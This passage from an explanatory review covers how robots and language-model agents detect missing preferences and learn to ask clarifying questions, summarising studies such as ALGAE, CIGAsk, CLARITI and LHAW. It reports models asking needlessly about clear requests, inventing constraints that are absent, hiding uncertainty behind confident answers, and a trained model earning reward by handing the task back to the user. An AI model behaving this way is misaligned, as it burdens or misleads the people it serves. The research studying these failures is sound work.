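When β is high, the person reliably picks paths that score well under the weights θ. When β is 0, every path is equally likely, whatever the weights. Here β describes the person's behaviour as a whole, whereas Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β. The program calculates a probability for every combination of weights and β. If the most likely β is low for every set of weights, no weighting of the listed features explains the person's behaviour, and the robot can stop and ask for clarification.

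In a test of the method, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's list had three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop.

| What people tried to do | On the list? | What the program inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | yes | the right weights with high confidence, from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Avoid their own body | no | low confidence in every hypothesis |
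| Avoid their own body, from another starting position | no | high confidence in "avoid the laptop", from some demonstrations |
| Stay close to the table | yes | no clear answer from one demonstration, the right weights from all 12 |

The third row shows the coffee example with real people. Some participants' paths avoided both the person and the laptop, so a feature on the list happened to explain them. Other participants went straight past the laptop, and combining all the demonstrations lowered the program's confidence. More varied demonstrations therefore help, but the robot has to get them before it acts.

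In the last row, no feature was missing. According to the robot's formula, the best path drops straight to the tabletop and stays there, but people lowered the cup gradually. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people demonstrate. They also expect detection to be harder with a richer hypothesis space, since some hypothesis will nearly always fit. This is a problem for systems that use a language model to generate a long list of features.

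They also built a faster version for people who correct a moving robot by pushing it. It compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Suppose the only known feature is height, and someone pushes with a force of 3 units downwards and 4 sideways. The squared force is 25, but pushing straight down would have needed only 9, so height doesn't account for the other 16. With 3 units down and 1 sideways, the unexplained part is only 1. The estimate of β is inversely proportional to the unexplained part, so it is 16 times as high for the second push.

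Another 12 people tried this version. They corrected the height of the cup above the table in some tasks and its angle in others. When the feature they corrected wasn't on the robot's list, the robot ended up significantly closer to the behaviour they wanted than a robot with a fixed β (p = 0.001). When the feature was on the list, the two did about equally well. Participants reported less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because the robot's only response to pushes it couldn't explain was to learn less from them. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask about these pushes instead, but they didn't test this.

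### Adding the missing feature

ALGAE, the method that Peng and colleagues describe in their paper on contrastive explanations, tries to work out what is missing. It starts from an incomplete list of features and a demonstration:

1. The program learns weights for the features on the list and calculates the best path according to them.
2. GPT-4o receives this path and the user's path, along with a description of the task and the scene. The prompt calls the user's path correct and the robot's path incorrect, and asks for one new feature that explains the difference.
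3. GPT-4o writes code that calculates the feature from the raw data.
4. The program adds the feature, learns the weights again and finds a new best path. If this is close enough to the user's path, the program stops. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.

In the coffee task, the robot's path might cross the laptop while the user's path curves around it. GPT-4o then only has to explain the detour, which is easier than guessing everything that might matter to someone carrying coffee.

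The researchers compared ALGAE with asking GPT-4o for all the features at once, and with asking it for both the features and their weights. A score of 1 is the best available path and 0 the worst. These are the scores for a simulated robot arm that had to carry the cup to a new destination:

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Features listed at once | Features and weights listed at once | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
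| Distance from laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Height above table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Angle of cup | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Distance from person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

ALGAE scored far higher on the laptop, but no better than the third method on distance from the person. The scores for height and distance from the person are imprecise, with standard errors of 0.12 for ALGAE. In three simple grid worlds, where an agent had to avoid a stove, avoid lava or find water, ALGAE scored 0.99 or 1.00, and the two listing methods scored between 0.72 and 0.86. Listing everything at once tended to produce many irrelevant features, which the program then had to weigh using very few demonstrations.

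In the simulations, ALGAE decided whether its list was complete by comparing the robot's path with the user's path on the true features, including any that the robot was still missing. A real robot can compare the paths only on the features it already has. If those are uprightness and height, the paths may match perfectly even though one of them crosses the laptop, and the robot will stop looking for features too early. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a person could judge the robot's behaviour instead. The scores therefore measure how well GPT-4o proposes features when there is a reliable check for whether any are still missing.

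The arm's prompt also made the guessing easier, because the only objects it listed were the person, the laptop and the tabletop, and it included the risk that the fragile cup would slip. The researchers also tried ALGAE on a real Spot robot in a more cluttered room, with three tasks such as carrying a wet rag without dripping on a textbook. ALGAE outperformed the method that lists features and weights by a wider margin there, because that method included unnecessary features such as the distance to every object in the room.

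ALGAE can only add features that code can calculate from the robot's data, so it would never add the temperature of the coffee. It also needs a demonstration that takes into account the feature missing from the list. Merker and colleagues' method can handle a feature that the user neglects, but only if that feature is already on the list. If the laptop isn't on the list and the user also neglects it, neither method will find it.

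A proposed feature may also fit the existing evidence by coincidence. In *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, Cordella and Cappelli (2026) deal with this by testing every proposal on new cases. Their program learns the words of an invented language from a speaker's descriptions of simple scenes. It considers 32 possible meanings for each word, but two words have meanings outside that set. One depends on earlier scenes, and the other changes with context. A language model proposes rules for these words. The program checks each rule against everything the speaker has said, then uses it to predict how the speaker will describe new scenes.

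Without a language model, the program learned none of the difficult words. It learned 18% of them with Claude Haiku 4.5, 72% with the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, which proposed the right rule more often, and 100% when the researchers put the right kinds of rules into the program themselves. The program never accepted a wrong meaning, because its tests rejected the wrong rules.

This is encouraging for robots that propose their own features, but the invented world has only 32 scenes and the speaker never makes a mistake. When Cordella and Cappelli added errors to 10% of the words in a separate test, the program usually returned no meaning. People choosing between paths are probably less consistent than a speaker who gets 10% of words wrong.

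### What language models leave out

Using a language model does not necessarily remove the limit, because a model that can name almost any feature when asked about it may not think of that feature unprompted during a task. Jin and colleagues' interviewers could presumably all have named colour and layout as features of websites, yet they found almost none of the requirements about visual style.

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 is another example. The user wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue et al., 2026) introduces 1,145 questions of this type, each with an impossible plan hidden among distracting numbers. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the impossible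 plan in only 54.8% of them.

That figure doesn't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that had already caused failures. When the researchers asked again without the original task, the models could often state the fact they had failed to apply, so the task had failed to elicit knowledge they already had.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, found the opposite problem. They wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden constraint. For instance, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. The five models that handled the pairs best missed the constraint in at most 4% of trials where it applied. But all ten models acted as if there were a constraint in 12% to 39% of trials where there wasn't one, compared with about 10% for people. A robot with this tendency would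 avoid the laptop, but it might also ask unnecessarily about the apple.

The two studies differ on whether better prompts help. Wu and colleagues report that simple changes to the prompt closed much of the gap. In the other study, a prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions that mostly contained a constraint, but didn't make the model better at telling the paired questions apart. Only one of the 12 planned comparisons between prompts showed an improvement. All of Wu and colleagues' questions contain a trap, so a prompt that made a model more suspicious would raise its score. The paired test is better evidence of whether a model notices the features that matter.

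Models have similar trouble with longer tasks. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models simple requests with unstated requirements, such as protecting someone's privacy, that the models could discover by exploring a simulated environment. The best model passed 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) asked models to infer a person's hidden goals in planning problems. In one set of problems, the best model identified 75% of the parts of those goals. But a model could find most of the parts and still get many complete answers wrong, possibly because models added goals the person didn't have.

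Even a model that can detect missing information may not mention it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can detect ambiguity to some extent when asked about it, but rarely mention it in ordinary answers. They were even less likely to ask for clarification when the prompt included retrieved documents, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The paper suggests that rewarding only accurate answers during training teaches models to hide uncertainty.

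Newer models have replaced many of those in these studies and may well overlook less. Most of the tests concern things that nearly everyone would agree on once someone pointed them out, such as the need to bring the car to the car wash, and better common sense will help with those. But a robot with better common sense still won't know that a chipped bowl belonged to the user's grandmother unless the user mentions it, or the robot sees them take unusual care with the bowl and asks why.

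## Training models to ask better questions

A model that can detect a gap in a request will often answer anyway, partly because of how developers train it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, point out that training mostly teaches models to answer questions and gives them little guidance on when to ask one. The people or programs that grade a model's replies also tend to reward fluent text. A clarifying question proves useful only after the user replies, so a grader who sees just the model's next message has good reason to prefer an answer.

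### Why rewarding the final answer gives weak guidance

One remedy is to use reinforcement learning on whole conversations with a simulated user, rewarding the model if its final answer is right. The model tries several conversations for each request, a program scores them, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring conversations more likely.

Suppose a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward", an accounting figure, without saying they mean 2019, and the table covers both 2018 and 2019. A model that guesses the year will be right half the time, and training will reinforce guessing each time it is right. If the model asks for "more context" and then asks which year, both questions get equal credit for a correct answer, although only the second helped. If the model never asks a useful question in its training conversations, it can't learn to ask one.

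Questions are harder to score when tasks are longer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* that the score for a document of 500 words or more is a weak measure of any single question, especially early in training, when useful questions are rare. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) point out in *Asking What Matters* that scoring one set of questions in programming can mean running an agent for up to 30 steps.

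An early attempt, *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), had a model generate conversations, then trained it on the ones with good outcomes. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) object in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that this method gives no separate credit to the question that revealed the missing fact.

### CIGAsk: measuring what a reply adds

Li, Wu and Meng's own system, CIGAsk, scores each question by how much the user's reply helps. It keeps a frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training. The program calculates the probability that the frozen copy gives to the right answer, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply removed:

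IG = log P(right answer, with the reply) − log P(right answer, without it)

In an invented example, the frozen copy gives the 2019 figure a probability of 0.4. If the model asks "Which year?" and the user says 2019, the probability rises to 0.8, and IG is log 2, or 0.69. If the model asks for more context and the user repeats the request, the probability stays at 0.4 and IG is 0. This measure scores the reply the user actually gave, unlike expected information gain. Computing it requires the right answer, so it can be used only in training.

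The full reward is

R = F1 + 0.3 · IG + bonus

F1 measures the word overlap between the model's final answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The bonus depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 if it answers an ambiguous request without asking, or if it asks about a clear one. It gets no bonus for answering a clear request directly.

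The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 15,087 questions about financial reports, with GPT-4o as the simulated user. Removing parts of the reward shows what each one does:

| Version | F1 | F1 when it asked | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 0.312 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted to ask first every time | 0.177 | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
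| Fine-tuned on example conversations | 0.581 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |
| Final answer and IG | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
| Final answer and bonus | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
| All three | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |

The model never asked a question after imitating about 1,300 example conversations, even though the researchers had chosen them to teach clarification. Rewarding only the final answer barely increased how often it asked. The bonus mainly taught the model when to ask, and information gain (IG) made its questions more useful.

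The full system still asks too often. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, then out of 1,000 requests the model asks for clarification on about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so three in five of its questions are unnecessary. The same training method led to far fewer unnecessary questions with Google's Gemma 2, which asked for clarification on about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones.

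Freezing the copy seems to matter, because when the model in training supplied the probabilities itself, F1 fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests. But each of these figures comes from a single training run, and runs can differ. In one run in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model trained with the same basic algorithm stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training conversations. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that called for two or more.

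### Credit for uncovering hidden information

CIGAsk needs a short right answer whose probability it can calculate, and a lesson plan has no such answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues therefore reward a question for the information it brings out. They took writing tasks from a collection of 519 templates by professionals in 25 fields, such as medicine and law. The model sees the goal and the basic facts, but not the expert's procedure or the requirements for the finished document. A simulated user sees everything. For each question, the simulated user lists the hidden sentences it would use in its reply, and the rule is simple:

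r = 1 if the reply uses at least one hidden sentence, and 0 otherwise

After up to five questions, GPT-4o writes the document, and a judge model checks it against a list of requirements. The documents met 65% of the requirements when the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model asked the questions, 50% when the same model asked them before training, and 51% when GPT-4o asked them. The trained model's score was 18% higher than that of OpenAI's o3-mini. Fine-tuning on invented conversations made both Qwen and GPT-4o slightly worse.

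The rule gives the same credit for a trivial hidden sentence as for a vital one. It also rewards some questions that hand the task back to the user. When asked to plan maths lessons for seven-year-olds, the trained model asked the user how it could "create a flexible lesson-plan framework" that adapts to the pupils. A teacher who requested a lesson plan would expect the model to work that out, but the simulated user can answer because it has the expert's procedure, so the question earns full credit.

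Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give more credit for details that matter more. They start from a very detailed description of an image, break it into separate details and hide some of them. The model questions a simulated user and writes its own description, and a judge checks which hidden details it contains:

u = (total weight of the hidden details recovered) / (total weight of all hidden details)

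For example, a program might hide a car's colour (weight 0.9), the time of day (0.5) and the number plate (0.1). A model that recovers only the colour scores 0.9/1.5 = 0.60, while one that recovers only the number plate scores 0.07. The model is still rewarded for the final result, but it gets partial credit for each detail it recovers, so it has more to learn from. In practice the weights made little difference, since counting every detail equally ranked the systems in the same order.

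### Grading the question itself

Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, do without hidden information and have another language model grade each question:

R = format + quality

The format part is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and its question between the right markers. For the quality part, Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the question is relevant, clear and specific, follows from the conversation, and moves the task forward. The training data are 25,000 invented conversations about booking hotels, restaurants and trains.

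After this training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 46.2% of bookings, up from 25.6%, and needed an average of 5.8 turns instead of 8.1. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 44.1%. A simpler method trains the model on pairs of conversations, one in which the assistant asks and succeeds and one in which it doesn't ask and fails. That method reached 45.7%, and its difference from 46.2% is well within the margin of error. The researchers evaluated the system on the training portion of the booking dataset, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks. They also acknowledge that the reward doesn't discourage unnecessary questions.

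Deng, Li and colleagues found that using a judge of question quality to supply the reward can work poorly. They trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. Their reward resembles CIGAsk's, but measures the change in the probability of the user's true goal, as calculated by the model in training instead of a frozen copy. The agent's average success rate rose from 15.4% without questions to 17.8%. When the judge supplied the reward instead, success fell to 13.2%. All of that drop came from the airline tasks, which numbered only 50 and which the model hadn't trained on. The judge's criteria for good questions may not have carried over to a new subject.

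### Charging for questions and words

One system in *When to Ask, When to Answer* was no more accurate than a system that never asked, so its questions only lowered its reward, from 0.584 to 0.486. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put a price on each question and each word:

R = accuracy − α · (number of questions) − β · (words in the final answer)

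Accuracy ranges from 0 to 100. The model's prompt includes the penalties α and β, so one model can learn to behave differently for a driver who can't read a long answer and for someone at a desk who dislikes being questioned.

One of the ambiguous questions in their data asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's team or the women's. The accuracies and word counts below are invented, with a price of 20 per question and 5 per word:

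| Request | Response | Accuracy | Questions | Words | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | guess the men's team | 50 | 0 | 2 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| Ambiguous | ask, then answer | 90 | 1 | 2 | 90 − 20 − 10 = 60 |
| Ambiguous | give both answers | 90 | 0 | 12 | 90 − 60 = 30 |
| Clear | answer | 85 | 0 | 2 | 85 − 10 = 75 |
| Clear | ask, then answer | 90 | 1 | 2 | 90 − 20 − 10 = 60 |

Asking a clarifying question improves the score on the ambiguous request because it raises accuracy by 40 points and incurs a penalty of 20. It doesn't improve the score on the clear request, where it raises accuracy by only 5 points. If the penalty per word fell to 0.7, giving both answers to the ambiguous request would score 81.6, compared with 68.6 for asking.

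To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, the researchers average the reward over all the meanings a request could have. They then find the best strategy for each pair of penalties, such as asking first and giving a short answer, and train the model on the best conversations that used that strategy.

On ambiguous questions about financial reports, a Gemma 2 model trained this way earned an average reward of 54.3 across all the penalties for asking a clarifying question. The untrained model earned 45.5 if it always asked and 42.4 if it always answered directly. Some of the gain came from better answers, since accuracy on clear questions also rose, from 71.5 to 79.5. The trained model asked less often when the penalty was higher, including at penalties it hadn't seen in training. Prompting alone didn't reliably produce this behaviour, and Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty rose. Someone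 still has to choose the penalties, and the researchers leave open how a system would learn them from a user's behaviour.

### Which missing information matters

Before designing a reward, Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured which kinds of information are worth asking for. They worked with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real reports of software problems, each with tests that check whether a proposed fix works. They used experts' notes on 112 especially vague reports to define six categories of missing information, such as what exactly fails and which software versions are involved.

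GPT-5 then rewrote each of the 500 reports three times, leaving out different categories of information. A programming agent tried to fix the problems described in 700 of the shortened reports without asking questions. It succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

The researchers divided this loss among the categories using Shapley values, which game theory uses to split a joint result among the players who produced it. A player's share is the average amount they add, over every order in which the players could join. Suppose an agent fixes 20% of problems with neither error messages nor implementation details, 32% with only error messages, 26% with only implementation details, and 44% with both.

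| Order | Error messages add | Implementation details add |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages first | 12 | 12 |
| Implementation details first | 18 | 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 15 | 9 |

The two values add up to 24, the whole improvement from 20% to 44%. Six categories can join in 720 orders.

The researchers didn't run the agent on every combination. They trained three statistical models to predict success from the categories present in a report, and calculated Shapley values for the predictions. Each category's value became its weight in the reward. The table also shows what the trained model, CLARITI, and GPT-5 went on to ask about:

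| Category | Weight | CLARITI's questions | GPT-5's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 | 26.4% | 10.2% |
| Implementation details | 0.184 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| Version and environment | 0.163 | 16.1% | 19.5% |
| Steps to reproduce the problem | 0.143 | 19.6% | 30.2% |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 | 16.7% | 21.5% |
| External references | 0.065 | 5.5% | 2.2% |

It makes sense that error information comes first, because an error message often points to the faulty file. But the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers treat the ranking as no more than indicative. The statistical models were right a little over 80% of the time, while always predicting failure would have been right for 76% of the shortened reports. (The paper gives a much lower baseline of 52%, which is hard to square with the agent's success rate.)

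Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the information people most often leave out isn't the most useful, but their paper reports the omission rates inconsistently. According to the text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of the vague reports and error information from 33%. The table has these the other way round. If the table is right, error information is both the most useful category and the one people most often omit.

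### Which questions users can answer

An important question helps only if the user can answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about the shortened reports. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could copy or look up, such as "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it failed) or "Which Python version?" Unanswerable ones were about the program's inner workings or required a judgement, such as which version would be best. When the models asked more questions about a report, a smaller share were answerable and the success rate levelled off.

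The test only roughly indicates which questions people can answer. A real user could run a command and share the result even if the original report didn't mention it, while another might not understand a report they had copied from a colleague.

### CLARITI's reward and results

CLARITI is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes all its questions before the programming agent starts work. It first learned from 3,000 examples, then from reinforcement learning on 1,000 more, with a larger Qwen model as judge. The reward is the average of four scores:

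| Score | How the judge calculates it |
|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | 1 minus the share of questions the shortened report already answers |
| Diversity | 1 minus the share of questions that resemble others in the set or those asked about other reports |
| Answerability | the share of questions the full report answers |
| Relevance | the average weight of the categories the questions ask about |

The judge works through the scores in this order, and a set of questions that fails at one stage gets zero for the later ones. Otherwise the model could earn points for questions that yield no new information. For example, if a report says that a build failed with exit code 1, the question "What exit code does the build return?" is easy to answer and concerns an error, but the report already contains the answer. All four scores are shares or averages, so asking more questions doesn't by itself raise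 them.

The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 shortened reports from software projects that weren't in its training data. GPT-5 played the user.

| Questioner | Problems fixed | Average questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
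| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI fixed about as many problems as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Its lead of three reports out of 250 is too small to mean anything. The researchers describe the result as 88% of what the agent achieves with the full report. But the agent achieves 54% of that without asking any questions, so it is more informative to say that CLARITI's questions recovered three quarters of the performance lost without the full report.

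One bug report described unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for a screenshot, a short example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from "TeX glue", a detail of the typesetting program that few users would recognise. On another report, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and CLARITI asked none. GPT-5 was still better at spotting gaps that require a deep understanding of the code.

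The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5, which has since been superseded. Its prompt asked for "a limited number" of questions without giving a figure, and a limit of three might have removed much of the difference. The reason CLARITI works is also unclear. Performance fell by 12 points when the researchers removed the answerability score from the reward, which they attribute to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's instructions. But that version's questions were only slightly less answerable (34% against 37%). Before reinforcement learning, the figure was 38%, yet the questions hardly helped the agent. The parts of the reward clearly help when combined, but the measured answerability of the questions doesn't explain the results.

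### From general questions to specific ones

CLARITI asks all its questions at once, so it doesn't need to put them in order. Montazeralghaem and colleagues take user profiles apart to teach a model what order to ask in. A profile might describe someone who likes action and comedy, silly humour and Steven Spielberg films, and has little interest in animated musicals.

1. A language model sorts the items in the profile from general to specific and writes a question that would bring out each one.
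2. The program removes the most specific item, here the one about animated musicals. It records what is left of the profile together with the question about the removed item.
3. It repeats this until the profile is empty. The last question it records is about genres.
4. A second model learns to produce the recorded question when it sees the matching partial profile.

When the profile is empty, the trained model first asks about genres. As answers come in, it asks about directors and visual style, and later about humour and special effects. The model learns by imitating the recorded questions, without any reward.

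The researchers tested this with film profiles that a language model had written from people's ratings. The model asked a simulated user up to ten questions, and a program compared the answers with the true profile. The score on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, rose from 0.40 before training to 0.68 after. This shows that the model can rebuild a profile, but not that its recommendations improve. The method also teaches the model a fixed idea of what is general, whether or not a general question would narrow the choice most. For a user who watches anything by one director, a single answer could be enough to choose a film, but the model would probably ask about genres first.

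### What simulated users hide

Every system in this section was trained with simulated users or on conversations written by a language model. A simulated user has the full report, profile or description from the start, whereas real people may not know what they want until they see an example. A model trained on complete profiles learns to ask about the kinds of things profiles contain, and gets "No preference" if it asks about anything else.

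The simulated user's behaviour also affects which questions the model learns to ask. Deng, Li and colleagues found that if the simulated user reveals the goal in reply to a vague question, the model collects the reward without learning to ask anything specific. They therefore used a strict simulated user that gives information only when the question is specific and relevant. CIGAsk likewise instructs its simulated user to reject vague questions and to keep replies under 20 words. This strictness prevents the model from earning rewards with vague questions, but it also penalises open-ended questions, which worked well with real people in the GATE study. A model trained this way may stop asking the questions best suited to finding a feature it has missed.

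A simulated user can be too weak as well. When Li, Wu and Meng replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model, CIGAsk's F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.677. In eight conversations they checked by hand, the small model's answers matched the user's intention only once. Asked which period it meant, it answered the 2019 fiscal year, although the hidden intention was the first to the second quarter. A 7-billion-parameter model got all eight right and worked almost as well as GPT-4o.

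Most simulated users answer the fifth question as patiently as the first. To compensate, Berant and colleagues penalize the model for asking questions, and Pranav M R and colleagues train with some simulated users who stop answering after a while. In all of these systems, the user's hidden goal stays the same however leading the question is, so none of them accounts for questions that change what the user wants.

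### Results with real people

Only Pranav M R and colleagues had people answer a trained model's questions. In a preregistered study with 456 sessions, 76 people tried to reproduce a reference image by describing it to an assistant. They wrote their own requests and decided when to stop. With the trained version of Qwen3-8B, their images matched the reference significantly better than with the original model, and they answered significantly fewer questions and spent less time. This is good evidence that skills a model learns with simulated users can carry over to real people.

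Huang, Chen and colleagues also involved people, but only to judge questions, not to answer them. Three annotators compared 30 pairs of outputs from the trained model and o3-mini. They preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20% of the time, with the rest tied. They were told to favour questions that would inspire ideas in a brainstorming session, which may explain why they liked questions that handed the task back to the user.

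The evaluations of CIGAsk, SpeakRL, CLARITI, the priced reward and the profile method all used simulated users. Even in the image study, participants could check each answer against a picture in front of them. Someone who wants an illustration for a birthday card has no such picture and may be deciding what they want as they answer.

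## What questions gain and what they cost the user

A question can improve an assistant's work and still not be worth interrupting the user. Most recent evidence on this trade-off comes from tests of agents, language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

### Measuring the gain and the burden

These tests usually take a task that an agent can complete with full instructions, then remove something from the instructions. The researchers measure success with the full instructions, with the shortened ones, and with the shortened ones plus a chance to ask. The share of lost performance that questions recover is

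(success with questions − success without) / (success with full instructions − success without)

If an agent completes 90% of tasks with full instructions, 40% when it has to guess and 75% when it can ask, asking recovers 35 of the 50 percentage points lost to guessing, or 70%.

The burden has several parts: how many questions the user gets, how many of them were necessary, when they arrive, how long they take to answer and how mentally demanding people find them. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, combine gain and burden in one number, the gain per question. It is the improvement in percentage points divided by the total number of questions. Here are two invented systems on the same 100 tasks:

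| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success without questions | 40% | 40% |
| Success with questions | 75% | 60% |
| Success with full instructions | 90% | 90% |
| Lost performance recovered | 70% | 40% |
| Questions asked | 200 | 40 |
| Gain per question | 0.175 points | 0.5 points |

System A is more accurate, but system B has the higher gain per question. The better choice depends on how long the user takes to repair a failed task and to answer a question. A asks 160 more questions than B and completes 15 more tasks. If a repair takes half an hour and an answer takes a minute, A saves 450 minutes of repairs for 160 minutes of answering. If a repair takes only five minutes, A saves 75 minutes of repairs for the same 160 minutes of answering, so B is the better choice.

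Gain per question can only be compared within one test. In a test with twice as many tasks, the same agent would ask twice as many questions for the same gain in percentage points, so its score would halve. The measure also favours an agent that packs three questions into one message.

### How much performance the answers restore

LHAW takes its tasks from three existing tests: MCP-Atlas (using online tools), TheAgentCompany (office work at a simulated software company) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code). A language model deleted one or two pieces of information from each task, such as the goal, a rule or the location of a file. Pu and colleagues then ran agents on the shortened tasks to see whether the deletion mattered. In the final set of 285 tasks, agents always failed on 121, got varying results on 94 and reliably worked out the missing information on 70. A simulated user answered questions,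 but only about the deleted information.

These are the results for the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks. Each model had three attempts at each task and passed if at least one succeeded. The question counts are calculated from the paper's averages.

| Model | Full instructions | No questions | With questions | Loss recovered | Questions | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 58% | about 207 | 0.15 |
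| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 67% | about 186 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 48% | about 162 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 43% | about 139 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 55% | about 484 | 0.07 |

Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too many questions and the Gemini models too few. On these tasks GPT-5.2 did ask more than twice as many questions as Opus 4.5 for about the same gain. On the code repairs, though, its frequent questions helped raise its score from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 and the Gemini models rarely asked and gained at most four points. Gemini 3 Pro had the study's highest gain per question, 0.24 on the office tasks. That is weak evidence in its favor, because it asked only about 20 questions and improved by 4.8 points, or roughly four tasks out of 85.

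The same researchers added a short note about the user's situation to Sonnet 4.5's prompt. When the note described a very busy user, the model asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points of partial credit. With no note, it asked 186 and gained 23.3. When the note said the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. Going from 124 to 186 questions added one point for every nine extra questions, while going from 186 to 266 added one for every 35. The model evidently asked its most useful questions first, and users can reduce interruptions by telling it they want fewer.

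Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could make a task harder for agents than deleting the detail would, because agents guessed confidently at what the phrase meant, whereas an obvious gap might have prompted them to ask.

### Noticing the gap, asking about it and using the answer

An agent that fails on an incomplete request may not have noticed that information was missing, or it may have asked a poor question or made poor use of the reply. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests for each of these failures separately. The study used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 software problem reports in SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as error messages, and then to play a user who had the full report.

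To test whether agents detect missing information, the researchers gave each one either a full or a shortened report and checked whether it asked anything in its first three turns. When the prompt allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask for 44% of the shortened reports and asked needlessly for 8% of the full ones. When the prompt described questions as critical to success, those figures fell to 18% and 3%. No other model improved as clearly. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any prompt. With the strongest prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions for 94% of the shortened reports and 93% of the full ones, so the encouragement made it ask more often but not more selectively.

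The researchers then required every agent to ask questions. All six models solved significantly more problems than without questions, but significantly fewer than with the full report. The paper's reported improvement of "up to 74%" is relative, such as a rise in success rate from 23% to 40%. With questions, Sonnet 4 reached 61% of its full-report success rate and the older Sonnet 3.5 about 80%. These ratios count all the problems a model solved, not just the gain from asking, so they partly reflect how well it guesses.

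More information didn't reliably produce better repairs. Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions per problem and Sonnet 4 asked four, but they solved similar shares of the problems (46% and 42%). When the user told Qwen which files to change, it still tended to search for them, and it solved 40% of those problems compared with 48% of the others. Sonnet 4 looked through the code before asking, so it didn't ask the user about things it could find there.

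If models are better at coding than at noticing gaps, one remedy is to have a separate agent look for the gaps. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) describes such a system, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system solved 69.4% of shortened SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs.

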